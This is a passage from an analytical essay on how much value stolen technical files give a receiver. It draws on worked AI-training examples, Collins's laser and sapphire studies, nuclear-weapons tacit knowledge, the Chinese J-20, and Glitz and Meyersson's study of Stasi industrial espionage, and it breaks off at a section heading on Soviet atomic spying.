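Stolen experiment records also show a company what not to try. Suppose exactly one of ten candidate methods improves a model, and testing each method requires a large training run. A company that tries them in random order needs 5.5 runs on average, including the successful one. Another company's records of these tests would reduce that number.

| What the receiver knows at the start | Large runs needed, on average | Runs saved |
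|---|---|---|
| Nothing about which method works | 5.5 | 0 |
| Six of the nine failures | 2.5 | 3 |
| All nine failures, or simply which method works | 1 | 4.5 |

Each failed method that the receiver can rule out saves half a run on average. If a run costs $20 million and takes a month, the full records save $90 million and four and a half months. A receiver with enough machines could test all ten methods at once. The records would then save it $180 million but no time.

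As the last row shows, knowing the winner is as useful as knowing all nine failures. Anyone who steals the finished code already has the winner, so knowing the failures adds nothing to that search. It becomes useful when the receiver wants to improve on the stolen system and has to choose what to try next.

DeepSeek's spending gives some idea of how much of a model's cost lies outside the final training run. The company reported spending $5.6 million on the final run for its V3 model, a figure that excludes earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who estimate its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. Only part of that money went to failed experiments, since it also paid for successful ones and for machines with other uses. Still, a follower who could skip even a tenth of the earlier work might save more than the final run cost.

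The worked example overstates the value of the stolen records because it assumes that every test needs a large run. Companies usually try ideas on small models first. If a test at a hundredth of the cost of a large run gave a reliable answer, the whole search would cost about a twentieth of a large run, and the records could save no more than that. The records are most valuable for methods that fail only at full size.

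A record of failure can also be wrong. Aschenbrenner recounts that in 1940 Enrico Fermi, working in the United States, measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons and found that it could serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Fermi kept the result secret after appeals from the physicist Leo Szilard. In early 1941 Walther Bothe made the same measurement in Germany, got it wrong and concluded that graphite was unsuitable. The German project chose heavy water instead, and Aschenbrenner believes that this doomed it. He tells the story to show how much one secret number can be worth, but it also shows the risk of relying on negative knowledge, since anyone who had stolen Bothe's result and believed it would have given up a method that worked.

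Records also go out of date. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that some insights give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. According to Amodei, the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year, so a receiver using a six-month-old recipe pays about twice as much as the leaders for the same result. If costs fell twice as fast, it would pay four times as much. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it used to. This estimate doesn't measure cost, but it suggests that stolen records now go out of date sooner. A receiver two years behind can still learn from year-old records, but one three months behind probably can't, although its engineers would understand them best.

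### Documents written for new staff

In a company with thousands of engineers, most newcomers can't learn a system from the person who built it, because people leave and teams use programs that other teams wrote. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that companies can't use many techniques without sharing them well beyond the researchers who found them. So engineers write manuals and design documents for readers they will never meet. A skilled new employee starts out not knowing the system, much like an engineer at the receiver. If the new employee can learn it from the documents, the engineer at the receiver should be able to learn much of it too.

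Companies also write for outsiders. Anthropic shared a private version of its August 2026 risk report with outside evaluators, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Outside reviewers need explanations that a colleague wouldn't, so a thief would probably find such a report easier to follow than an engineer's notes.

But new employees also learn by running the system, watching what it does, and asking colleagues which documents are out of date. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's team still interviewed about 15 employees, even though it had eleven weeks and a great deal of internal data from Anthropic.

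A receiver usually has no practitioner to ask, but it can load the stolen archive into a language model and ask questions about it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that AI tools inside a company may show employees material they have no permission to see, because the tools can search so much of the code. A receiver could use a model in the same way to find which of forty documents explains an abbreviation. The model can't supply an answer that nobody wrote down, and it may not identify a page as outdated unless a later one contradicts it.

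Companies could restrict their documents more tightly. Aschenbrenner thought that only dozens of people at a company need the details of any given breakthrough. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a later essay on the same problem, argues that security strong enough to stop a state would slow research a lot. If so, engineers must benefit considerably from the information that circulates now, though some of the slowdown would come from limits on conversations rather than on documents.

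### What Anthropic kept out of METR's report

Anthropic's behaviour is some evidence that written information is valuable to other AI developers. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that METR, for its assessment, saw measurements from several stages of training, the computation spent on each kind of training, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information before publication, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

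Anthropic evidently believed that competitors could gain from reading the report without its engineers there to explain it. METR also found some of the cuts hard to describe clearly without giving away the information itself, which fits the argument that some secrets are short.

The cuts are weaker evidence of how much a competitor would have gained. A company loses little by removing a passage, so Anthropic had reason to cut anything that might help a rival even slightly, and no rival has tested its judgement of what would help. The readers it had in mind, "other AI developers", have clusters and experienced staff. Such figures would help them decide where to spend their computation, but wouldn't teach a newcomer to run a cluster. Some of the evidence also came from interviews, so the cuts may include things that employees had explained aloud but nobody at Anthropic had written down.

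METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret it, even though they had the records and could question the people who had produced them. But they were trying to answer a hard question, which was how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. A competitor who only wanted to know how Anthropic divides its computation among different kinds of training would have had much less trouble with the same records.

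## The view that know-how stays with people and teams

The best evidence that know-how stays with people comes from cases where skilled scientists and engineers had accurate documents and still couldn't make something work. Harry Collins found some early cases in physics laboratories. Other writers have since extended the argument to nuclear weapons and fighter aircraft, where the recipients got information from spies as well as journals.

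### A laser that nobody built from the literature

In the summer of 1971 Collins set out to find every laboratory in Britain building a TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser that runs at atmospheric pressure. Higher pressure gives a gas laser more power, but it also tends to make the current arc through the gas instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, prevented arcs by using electrical pulses too short for them to build up, and announced the laser in 1970.

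*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) describes two government and five university laboratories in Britain, and the North American laboratories they learned from. The equipment for a TEA laser cost between £500 and £2,000, and any laser laboratory already had much of it. Someone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. A lack of money or equipment therefore explains few of the failures to build a working laser.

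Collins found nobody who had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and there was plenty to read. About thirteen papers a quarter cited Origin's original article, and preprints and internal reports also circulated. The laboratories that succeeded learned from others that already had a laser running, through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff. Two attempts to learn from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser failed.

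Even a visit often wasn't enough, because the people with working lasers did not fully understand them. One told Collins of having four contradictory theories of how the device worked. A scientist at Origin realized only from previous experience that another laboratory's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which everybody had thought insignificant. One British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, but could not get it to run and gave up.

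The information that source laboratories did pass on could also mislead. One of them supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to meet this standard could not overcome the difficulties. Two others had built lasers that worked well without such precision. One, also in Britain, had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and the other, in America, had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimates that cooperation would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

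These results apply only partly to theft, because the scientists who wrote the articles had reasons to leave things out. A member of Origin told Collins that the information in a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Scientists who feared competition answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Files stolen from inside an organization were meant for colleagues, so they should have fewer deliberate omissions.

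Collins mentions one much fuller article, with scale drawings, coordinates and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university group decided to build a laser from it, but first telephoned the authors to check the tolerances. After that call, which a thief with the same article could not have made, the group switched the electrodes from aluminium to graphite. Collins did not yet know whether the laser would work.

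### Three visits to measure a crystal

For about twenty years, physicists at Moscow State University reported that sapphire crystals could ring for far longer than anyone in the West had shown. The more slowly a crystal's vibrations die away, the higher its quality factor, or Q. The Russians had measured values up to 400 million at room temperature. Laboratories at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow wanted to match these values because sapphire looked like a good material for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors, but no Western group got much above 50 million.

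*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes the Glasgow group's week in Moscow in the summer of 1998 and a Russian physicist's week in Glasgow afterwards. Neither visit produced a high Q. The physicist, whom Collins calls Chekhov, left a crystal behind, and the group spent three weeks trying twenty ways of suspending it without measuring a Q above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that the crystal was not as good as he had said. He returned with another in the summer of 1999, and after a week's work they measured a Q of more than 100 million. By September, a member of the Glasgow group had repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

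To measure Q, the physicists hang the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, set it vibrating and time the decay. Any energy that leaks into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air lowers the measured Q. Chekhov used a very short thread, which was less likely to vibrate at the crystal's own frequency and drain its energy. He pumped out the air for only half as long as the Glasgow group did, because a poorer vacuum was good enough for trial runs. He also made tiny adjustments for days before accepting a low reading.

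Chekhov could have put all this in a letter. One Russian diagram even showed a short thread, but a reader could easily have assumed it wasn't drawn to scale. The Glasgow group needed someone to tell them the length mattered, and Chekhov had no reason to suspect they didn't know.

The visits also helped the Glasgow group keep going through months of failure, because they had watched Chekhov work and trusted him. A physicist told Collins that starting a helium-neon laser takes so much patience that nobody would believe it could work without already knowing that it did. A company that steals files describing a system in daily use at Google can be confident from the start that the system works.

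### Can a country forget how to build a bomb?

Knowledge that exists only in people can be lost when they are gone. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that if designers stop work and train no successors, nuclear weapons will in a limited sense have been "uninvented". A country that wanted them again would have to do something closer to reinventing than copying them. They think even a nuclear test ban could cause some of this loss.

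Their newspaper article on the same research, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, describes how badly some physicists underestimated the engineering. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, because he thought the task would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff. Soviet and British designers later tried to copy the American bomb, and both took longer than the Americans had taken to invent it.

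The American weapons laboratories had written much of their understanding into simulation programs of up to a million lines, but the designers Mackenzie and Spinardi interviewed insisted that the programs did not replace human judgement. A spy who stole the programs would not have known when to distrust their predictions. According to Dennis, between 10 and 30 percent of American nuclear tests checked those predictions, and designers were often happy with a result within 25 percent of the predicted one. An excellent astrophysicist needed about ten years to become a creative weapons designer, and the country had only about fifty such designers even at the height of the Cold War.

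This parallel with AI is weaker than it looks, because a weapons designer gets few chances to compare a program with a real explosion, while an engineer with a cluster can run stolen training code on a small model, see the result the same day and try again. Acquiring the judgement still takes time, but probably much less than ten years.

Dennis also describes Livermore, a second American weapons laboratory, founded in 1952. Its designers had all the written knowledge of Los Alamos, but their first two tests failed. Dennis attributes the failures partly to a lack of tacit knowledge. However, the designers were also trying new designs and materials instead of copying the old ones, and experienced designers might have failed at that too.

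The United States later came close to uninventing part of a weapon by accident. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) describes its repeated attempts to reproduce a warhead material code-named Fogbank, which it had last made in the 1980s. Few records of the process survived, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The government took ten years and spent more than $90 million to succeed. This supports MacKenzie and Spinardi's limited claim, since the government lost the knowledge and later recovered it. It doesn't show whether people matter more than documents, because the government had lost most of both.

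### Fifty terabytes and a fighter aircraft

Gilli and Gilli mainly examine whether a country can copy its rivals' most advanced weapons. They think this was fairly easy a century ago. In 1906 Britain launched a new kind of battleship, the Dreadnought, and Germany matched it within three to five years with little access to British technology.

China had far more help with its stealth fighter, the J-20, which it began developing in the late 1990s. In 2007, 2009 and 2011 Chinese hackers took about fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also obtained an American stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia, and recruited engineers who had worked for Western aerospace organizations. It commissioned the J-20 in 2017, and Gilli and Gilli judged the aircraft still inferior to the American F-22 of 2005. Engines were the worst problem. China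 spent about $22 billion on developing them between 2010 and 2015, yet one exploded in a ground test in 2015, and three years later Chinese engineers had reportedly not found the main cause.

Gilli and Gilli attribute the change since the Dreadnought to complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Each may interfere with others, and the number of pairs among n components is

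n(n − 1) / 2

An aircraft with 300 components has about 45,000 pairs of components, and one with 300,000 has about 45 billion. The components in most pairs never affect each other, but the number of things that can go wrong still grows much faster than the number of parts. Small faults can also have large effects. On a stealth aircraft, three screw heads that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch are enough to make it more visible to radar.

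### What a working team knows that its documents omit

Every real machine differs from its drawings, and an experienced team knows which differences it can ignore. The laser builders could use banister rail, but a stealth aircraft needs its screws flush. A drawing may give a strict tolerance in both cases without showing that it matters in only one. Gilli and Gilli quote the management scholar Marco Iansiti, who writes that a manufacturing employee with thirty years' experience will probably see that one design detail is easier to make than another, but may not be able to say exactly why.

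A team also remembers why its design is the way it is. Engineers build something, watch it fail and change it, so the finished version contains fixes for problems a newcomer can't see, and some of the choices look irrational to anyone who wasn't there. Mauro Gilli told Gady (2019), in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, that stolen designs may be out of date or contain instructions that make no sense to the reader. A recipient who removes an odd-looking safeguard may not learn its purpose until the original fault returns months later.

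No single engineer holds all of this knowledge. Kelly Johnson, Lockheed's most celebrated aircraft designer, believed that the company's first stealth aircraft would never fly. He was right that its shape could not fly by itself, but flight-control software that dozens of people had developed over more than twenty years made flight possible. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the later F-35. Gilli and Gilli conclude that one engineer who defects can supply only a fraction of the knowledge needed. This weakens the case for hiring engineers as well as for stealing documents. A company that hired Ding because it believed his claim to be one of fewer than ten people who could build such a platform would have gained only a small part of Google's know-how.

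Suppliers hold another part of the know-how. Lockheed had to develop special fuels, sealants, paints and wiring for the SR-71, a spy plane that flew at three times the speed of sound, because existing ones were unsuitable. An AI company likewise depends on the makers of its chips, network equipment and cooling systems, and a thief inside the company sees only what those makers have told it. The argument by Ding's lawyers that the documents were one piece of a puzzle relies on the same point. But a supplier will usually help any paying customer with its products, unless export controls forbid it, so whoever receives the stolen documents may be able to buy some of the missing know-how.

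### Objections to Gilli and Gilli

The political scientist Robert Farley objected that China was behind the United States in stealth but ahead of every other country. Gilli and Gilli replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that being second may mean little in air combat, where a minor defect can reveal an aircraft. They added that stealth had spread very slowly, even though a Soviet physicist had explained how to reduce radar reflections in 1962.

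Their reply is convincing about fighters, but it makes the argument less relevant to AI. An almost perfect copy of a stealth aircraft may be nearly useless, because the aircraft has to beat an enemy's radar, but an almost perfect copy of a cluster would still train models, perhaps 20 percent more slowly. Farley's point also matters more for measuring how much theft helps. China stole the most and came second, as one would expect if stealing helped, although it also spent far more than most countries.

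Mauro Gilli said the most common objection to the article was that a country with enough political will can always catch up. He answered that some techniques take long experience, however much a government wants them. Michael Horowitz, who had earlier warned that military technology could become increasingly "lootable", debated the article with its authors in *Correspondence* (2019). MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) attributes most of the Chinese military's current capabilities to absorbing foreign technology, but lists the difficulty of copying advanced technologies as a limit on that strategy. The two views are compatible if copying works for most equipment but fails for the most advanced.

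Gilli and Gilli's evidence on the J-20 ends in 2019. Asia Times later estimated that perhaps 300 J-20s were in service, but still described American dominance in the air as complete.

A more basic problem is that Gilli and Gilli never estimate how long China would have taken without the stolen designs. They point out that the J-20 took about twenty years, as the F-22 had. But the F-22's makers started with the world's best aerospace industry, while China's experience with combat aircraft was largely limited to Soviet designs of the 1950s and 1960s. If China would have needed thirty-five years by itself, stolen designs and other foreign help saved it fifteen. They also call the price difference between one J-20, at $100 to $120 million, and one F-22, at $143 million, unimpressive. But a stolen design mainly saves development costs, which the price of building one aircraft doesn't measure.

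### Unrecorded and unrecordable knowledge

Much of the knowledge missing in these cases could have been written down but was not. It was therefore not tacit in Gilli and Gilli's sense, which covers only knowledge that cannot be codified. They quote the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and co-authors as writing that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". In the sapphire paper, Collins separates five kinds of knowledge that people pass on in person, and a stolen file is more likely to contain some kinds than others. The last column of the table is an inference from his definitions, and the clamp is an illustration that Collins does not classify.

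| Kind | Why it is missing from a publication | Example | Could a stolen internal file hold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed | Its holder keeps it back, or the journal has no room | Details that laser builders did not volunteer | Yes, since colleagues need it |
| Mismatched salience | Its holder doesn't realize that the reader needs it | The short thread | Often, but the reader has to notice it |
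| Ostensive | People can point to it but can't convey it in words or pictures | How sharply a clamp should grip the thread | Rarely |
| Unrecognized | Nobody knows that it matters | The inductance of the transformer | By accident, if somebody recorded the value |
| Uncognizable | People can do it without knowing how | Forming a sentence in one's native language | No |

Collins thinks no uncognizable knowledge passed between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups already shared the broad language of science. American and Chinese AI engineers also share a great deal, including published papers and public software, so a recipient in China would probably already have most of this kind of knowledge.

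Stolen files lack both the facts that nobody recorded and the abilities that nobody can put into words, but the facts are easier to get another way. A receiver can learn an unrecorded fact by calling a former employee, or by making a good guess and testing it. Learning an ability that nobody can put into words takes months of practice or a teacher. Files also vary in value because some record more detail than others. Journal authors select what they think matters, but an automatic log records every setting, including ones that nobody has thought about. A log of the successful lasers would have listed their transformers, and a patient reader could have compared them.

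Know-how may be harder to write down than it looks in Collins's cases, because any detail seems simple to record once somebody has identified it. Before that, the laser builders could not know which of many unrecorded details to mention. One way to find out is to try to repeat the work. *Replication after Collins*, an ethnography of psychologists who repeat experiments, describes how repetition makes researchers reflect on the role of skill and experience.

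### Missing machines and independent discovery

A receiver can also fail for reasons unrelated to tacit knowledge. A spy ring led by John Walker helped the Soviet Union obtain information on how to make the quiet propellers of American submarines, but Soviet factories still couldn't make them because their milling machines were not accurate enough. Gilli and Gilli reasonably treat this as a lack of absorptive capacity, but the Soviet Union lacked a machine that it could in principle have bought. Trouble with jet engines may also come from inadequate furnaces, metals or tools as well as from inexperienced engineers. The laser study is much better at excluding such causes, though it covers a small laboratory device.

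Engineers also rediscover things without a teacher. By 1910 or 1911, German companies with no foreign partners were making modern ship turbines, some better than the British ones. Collins himself thought that a laboratory could reinvent the TEA laser without reading about it. He pointed to a French laboratory and a British government laboratory he calls Grimbledon, both at most six months behind Origin in building the more advanced version. The British universities that relied on Grimbledon for help could read the same articles, but Grimbledon had more resources and was well ahead of all of them in building lasers.

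## The view that it depends on the receiver, and the East German evidence

On the third view, the difference between Grimbledon and the British universities is typical. The more a receiver can already do, the more it gains from stolen files. They are worth a great deal to a near-peer, meaning an organization almost as capable as the one it robbed, but little to a novice. An engineer who runs 5,000 accelerators and has trouble connecting 10,000 knows which of a thousand stolen pages to open, whereas a beginner doesn't yet know what problems will come up.

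This view applies Cohen and Levinthal's concept of absorptive capacity to theft, but a near-peer that understands more of the files also has less left to learn. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the files answer every question that comes up in building a cluster, and that each question would otherwise take a month to settle.

| Receiver | Questions it can't answer from public sources | Share of the stolen answers it can use | Months saved | Months of work left |
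|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 90 | 1 in 10 | 9 | 81 |
| Experienced follower | 50 | 6 in 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Near-peer | 20 | 9 in 10 | 18 | 2 |

An experienced follower saves the most time from stolen documents and code, but a near-peer comes close to catching up. Whether the near-peer gains most therefore depends on whether gain is measured by months saved or by how soon the receiver will catch up. The view that the benefit depends on the receiver fits model weights less well, since even a novice with accelerators can run them.

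The view is also easy to defend dishonestly, because whenever a receiver succeeds, somebody can say it must have been capable all along. A fair test needs many receivers and a measure of each one's ability from before the files arrived. East Germany comes closest to providing both, because its spies supplied a whole economy for two decades and its intelligence service kept a list of what they sent.

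### The archive

The Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, ran informants in Western companies and universities. Its evaluators logged each item that arrived, with the date, the informant's code name and some keywords, and then passed the material to state-owned companies and research institutes. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used this log to estimate what the spying was worth between 1970 and 1989. In an earlier draft (2017), they counted 189,725 items on science and technology from 2,968 informants. Half of the informants sent four items or fewer. The most productive, code-named Froebel, worked at the East German embassy in Washington and sent 5,344.

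Companies could also place orders. Carl Zeiss Jena, a maker of optical and precision equipment, had a Stasi office on its premises.

To match reports to industries, Glitz and Meyersson took the 2,000 most common keywords and assigned as many as they could to sixteen sectors. In their appendix, for example, a report whose keywords include "microelectronics", "crystal growing" and "chemistry" counts towards both electronics and chemicals. Another, on a bucket-wheel excavator, drops out because they matched none of its keywords to a sector. About a fifth of the items drop out this way, some because they concern subjects outside the sixteen sectors, such as military medicine. About two-thirds of the remaining 151,627 items concern computers and electronics.

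### Estimating the effect

The outcome is total factor productivity (TFP), which is an industry's output relative to the labour and capital it uses. If two factories have the same workforce and equally valuable machines, and one produces twice as much, its TFP is twice as high. Better technology raises TFP, but so do better management and fewer stoppages.

For each sector, Glitz and Meyersson asked whether the productivity gap between West and East Germany narrowed faster after the Stasi had received more reports about that sector. They looked at reports from the previous three years and at the gap over the next three, to give engineers time to use the material. In simplified form, the regression is

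Δ ln(W/E) = ρ(S/Y) + ηR − θ ln(W/E) + sector effect + year effect + error

W and E are the sector's TFP in West and East Germany, and Δ is the change over three years. S is the number of reports, and Y is the sector's output in East Germany. R, a proxy for ordinary research, is the difference between the two countries in patent applications per unit of output. The sector effect accounts for anything that made one industry steadily catch up or fall behind, and the year effect accounts for anything that affected all industries at once. If ρ is negative, more spying was associated with a narrower gap.

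The term with θ allows for the possibility that an industry far behind may catch up faster anyway, because it has more to copy by any means. It also contains the test's measure of ability, the productivity gap at the start of each period. Glitz and Meyersson treat this gap as the sector's distance from the technological frontier, so they don't have to judge a receiver's competence by how well it later did.

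### The main results

Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without the spying, the ratio of East to West German TFP would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. If East German productivity was 30 percent of the West German level, it would have been 26 percent without the spying. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) expresses the same result as productivity about 15 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, and puts the returns at roughly 10 billion euros a year. The Stasi department that collected the material had around 260 full-time staff. Informants' pay and the cost of the engineers who worked on the material would add to the expense, but the spying would look cheap even if the estimate were several times too high.

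According to ITIF, an American technology policy institute, receiving one standard deviation more reports (about 1.4 per million euros of output) narrowed a sector's productivity gap with West Germany by 7.3 logarithmic percentage points. If a West German industry had been 4 times as productive as its East German counterpart, this would have reduced the ratio to about 3.7.

This gain can be converted only roughly into time saved. TFP in the average East German sector grew by about 4 percent every three years, according to the appendix, so a gain of 15 percent is worth about ten years of growth. That seems a lot for two decades of spying, which is a reason to treat the estimate as the upper part of a plausible range.

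The gains came mainly from relatively few high-quality items and were particularly large in sectors closer to the West German frontier. Both results bear directly on the third view. If files were equally useful to everyone, closeness to the frontier should not have mattered, and if anything the sectors further behind should have gained more, because more of what they received was new to them.

A later project on the same archive examined what made spies effective. The economist Milan Quentel presented this unfinished work, done with Glitz and another co-author, at a Hoover Institution (2024) workshop. The Stasi's evaluators graded each item, rating 14 percent "high" in value and a smaller share "very high". The top 5 percent of spies supplied around 60 to 70 percent of the high-value information. Spies sent more and better material after moving to a new employer, which suggests that access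 mattered a lot. The number of documents stolen is therefore a poor guide to a theft's value, whether the count is 189,725 or Ding's 1,255.

### Other explanations for the narrowing gap

The Stasi may have sent more spies into industries that the planners were about to favour. Those industries would then have caught up because of the investment, and the estimated effect of the reports would be too high. The Stasi may instead have concentrated on industries that were about to fall behind, in which case the estimate would be too low.

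Glitz and Meyersson dealt with this problem in two ways. They used informants already active in 1970, whose positions could not reflect later plans, to predict the flow of reports. They also used the departure of productive informants, many of whom presumably stopped because they retired, lost their jobs or risked discovery. Both methods keep only the variation in spying that the planners probably didn't choose. For output per worker, a simpler measure than TFP, their appendix gives an effect of 0.039 in the ordinary regression, 0.059 with the 1970 informants and 0.119 with the departures. So the planners' favouring of certain industries doesn't seem to explain the result.

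Glitz and Meyersson also checked whether the reports "explained" productivity gaps between West Germany and eighteen other developed countries. The Stasi didn't share its material with those countries, so the reports should have had no effect on those gaps, and in the draft there was no systematic effect. In the appendix, about four-fifths of the narrowing of the gap in output per worker between East and West Germany came from faster growth in the East and a fifth from slower growth in the West, as one would expect if East German factories were learning something.

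The statistical evidence is still fragile. The data cover only sixteen sectors, and ordinary tests can overstate the certainty of results from so few groups. Under a test designed for this problem, an effect this large on output per worker would appear about 12 percent of the time if spying did nothing, above the usual threshold of 5 percent. The result for TFP is stronger, at 5 percent when the three-year periods don't overlap. Over one-year periods, the departures method gives an effect of the opposite sign, but this probably means little because departures predict the flow of reports so poorly over a single year.

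Charts from the American Economic Association show that East German output of microcomputers and polyester rose along with the number of reports about them. But companies that planned to make more of a product would also have ordered more reports on it.

### Espionage and the receiver's own research

Sectors that received more reports later applied for fewer patents, according to a *Science* news article excerpted by OODA Loop. Meyersson told *Science* that espionage seemed to "eat up" investment in research, and called it a way to keep up but not a strategy for becoming a world leader. If so, theft can weaken the ability that makes stolen files useful, because a company that stops running its own experiments will understand less of the next files it steals.

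The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because patents are only a proxy for research. An engineer who spends two years adapting a stolen design to East German materials may learn a lot without producing anything new enough to patent. The East German electronics industry, which received the most stolen material, also applied for slightly more patents per unit of output than West Germany's, though it produced much less.

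The historian Kristie Macrakis, who spent more than a decade on the Stasi databases, has argued that the industrial espionage ultimately failed, Georgia Tech reports, partly because the secrecy of spying conflicts with the openness that good science needs. Macrakis still welcomed the new study for quantifying the earlier historical work. Zatlin's *Out of Sight* is more critical of the Stasi. Using the case of Gerhardt Ronneberger, one of its most capable spies, Zatlin argues that the agency undermined its intelligence gathering by separating observation from interpretation. A receiver organized this way could have an excellent document without recognizing its value.

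### The one-megabit chip

Copying worked well for East German computing at first. By 1970 its engineers had acquired and taken apart more than a dozen Western computers, including the IBM 360, the leading mainframe of the 1960s. By 1973 the state company Robotron was making 80 to 100 computers a year.

Chips were harder. In 1977 a report warned the ruling party's Central Committee that East Germany was up to nine years behind in microelectronics (Marotz, *On the way to world class*, 2021). The leadership responded with espionage and billions in research spending. In 1986 it commissioned a research centre in Dresden to develop a one-megabit memory chip with Carl Zeiss Jena (Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum, *Speicherbaustein U61000C*, 2024).

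That November, Wolfgang Biermann of Zeiss asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a Western one-megabit chip. According to Macrakis, quoted in the Glitz and Meyersson draft, an informant code-named Zelter delivered information on manufacturing highly integrated circuits in May 1988, a memory chip followed in June, and another informant, Joker, obtained the technology for the one-megabit chip on 3 September. Nine days later, on 12 September, the developers presented their own chip to Erich Honecker, the East German leader. Joker's delivery can hardly have helped them design it, although it might have helped a factory produce it afterwards.

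According to the museum, staff had swapped the original chip for a similar one shortly before the ceremony, and one of them still has the original. Even a genuine sample would have shown only that the developers could make one. A chip factory also needs a high yield, the share of chips that work, because a rejected chip takes as much labour and machine time as a good one. Low yields reduce an industry's productivity, and over the whole period the West German electronics industry was about eight times as productive as East Germany's. Meanwhile, Western companies were already developing the four-megabit chip.

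### Why the average gain and the failed chip are compatible

The appendix allows a direct comparison of sectors. The figures below are averages for 1970 to 1989, with the reports counted over three years.

| Sector | Reports per million euros of East German output | West German TFP as a multiple of East German | Average change in that multiple over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and electronics | 5.3 | 8.3 | +4% |
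| Furniture, jewellery and musical instruments | 2.9 | 15.6 | −6% |
| Chemicals | 2.2 | 7.8 | +2% |
| Metalworking | 1.2 | 12.6 | +1% |
| Machine building | 0.5 | 3.9 | −4% |
| Mining | 0.2 | 1.3 | −6% |

East German electronics had the most spying and still fell further behind West Germany. The industry became nearly 5 percent more productive every three years, while its West German counterpart improved by about 8 percent. The spying did not necessarily fail, since the stolen material could have sped up the East German industry considerably without closing the gap.

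A stolen design describes something that already exists, so its value depends on how fast the industry changes. In a slow-changing industry, a five-year-old design may still be close to the best available, but a chip design of that age belongs to an earlier generation. Kao and Tadepalli (2025), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, found a similar pattern among the victims in 164 cases of espionage against American companies. Revenue losses were concentrated in industries that spend relatively little on research, where technology is more settled. They also found no net rise in Chinese exports in the affected sectors, although China was the beneficiary in most cases. That is weak evidence that the thieves gained little, since a Chinese company can use stolen technology to sell at home.

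The third view could also explain the failed chip. East German electronics was far behind the frontier, so each report should have been worth less there than in machine building. If that is right, the Stasi devoted two-thirds of its effort to an industry poorly placed to benefit. But when Glitz and Meyersson leave electronics out, the estimated effect on output per worker falls from 0.039 to 0.025 and is no longer clearly different from zero. Electronics therefore seems to have gained something, which counts against the strict claim that a receiver far behind gets almost nothing.

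The sectors counted as "close to the frontier" in these data, meaning closest to West Germany in productivity, include mining, food, and oil refining. The productivity gap in mining may be small because technology made less difference in that industry, so it doesn't show that East German mining engineers were near-peers in the sense that matters for AI. The result supports the third view, but less directly than the abstract suggests.

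### Applying the evidence to AI

Most of the Stasi's technical informants were engineers or science graduates, often in the middle ranks of the companies they spied on. Peter Köhler, for example, worked for Texas Instruments. They could tell an important document from a routine one before sending it, and the Stasi could pass on requests from East German companies. So the archive shows how useful files are when practitioners choose them but stay in the West, not how useful they are without practitioners. A hacker who copies an entire server gets more files but much less of this judgement. The informants also sent samples, and an engineer can measure a real chip in ways that no document allows.

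The data cover whole industries, so they don't show whether a given factory used a given report. A sector might have gained because one excellent company understood everything and the rest understood nothing. That pattern would fit the third view very well, but it wouldn't be visible in industry averages.

East Germany was also cut off in ways that a modern receiver may not be. A Western embargo limited its access to advanced equipment, much as American export controls now limit China's access to the best accelerators. But a Chinese AI company can read published research and download public software, so it has less need to steal the basics and is probably better able to use whatever else it steals. A company with a cluster can also test stolen training code immediately, whereas East Germany needed a chip factory to use its stolen plans.

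## Soviet spying on the atomic bomb: how much time the documents saved

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and Britain followed in October 1952. Both had set out to copy the American plutonium bomb of 1945. Soviet designers had detailed reports from spies but nobody who had worked at Los Alamos, while Britain had scientists who had worked there but few of the laboratory's papers. The two countries differed in too many other ways for the three-year gap to show what documents are worth compared with people. But officials, historians and the bomb designers have estimated how much time the spying saved, and the Soviet record shows what the physicists did with the stolen reports.

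### What each country started with

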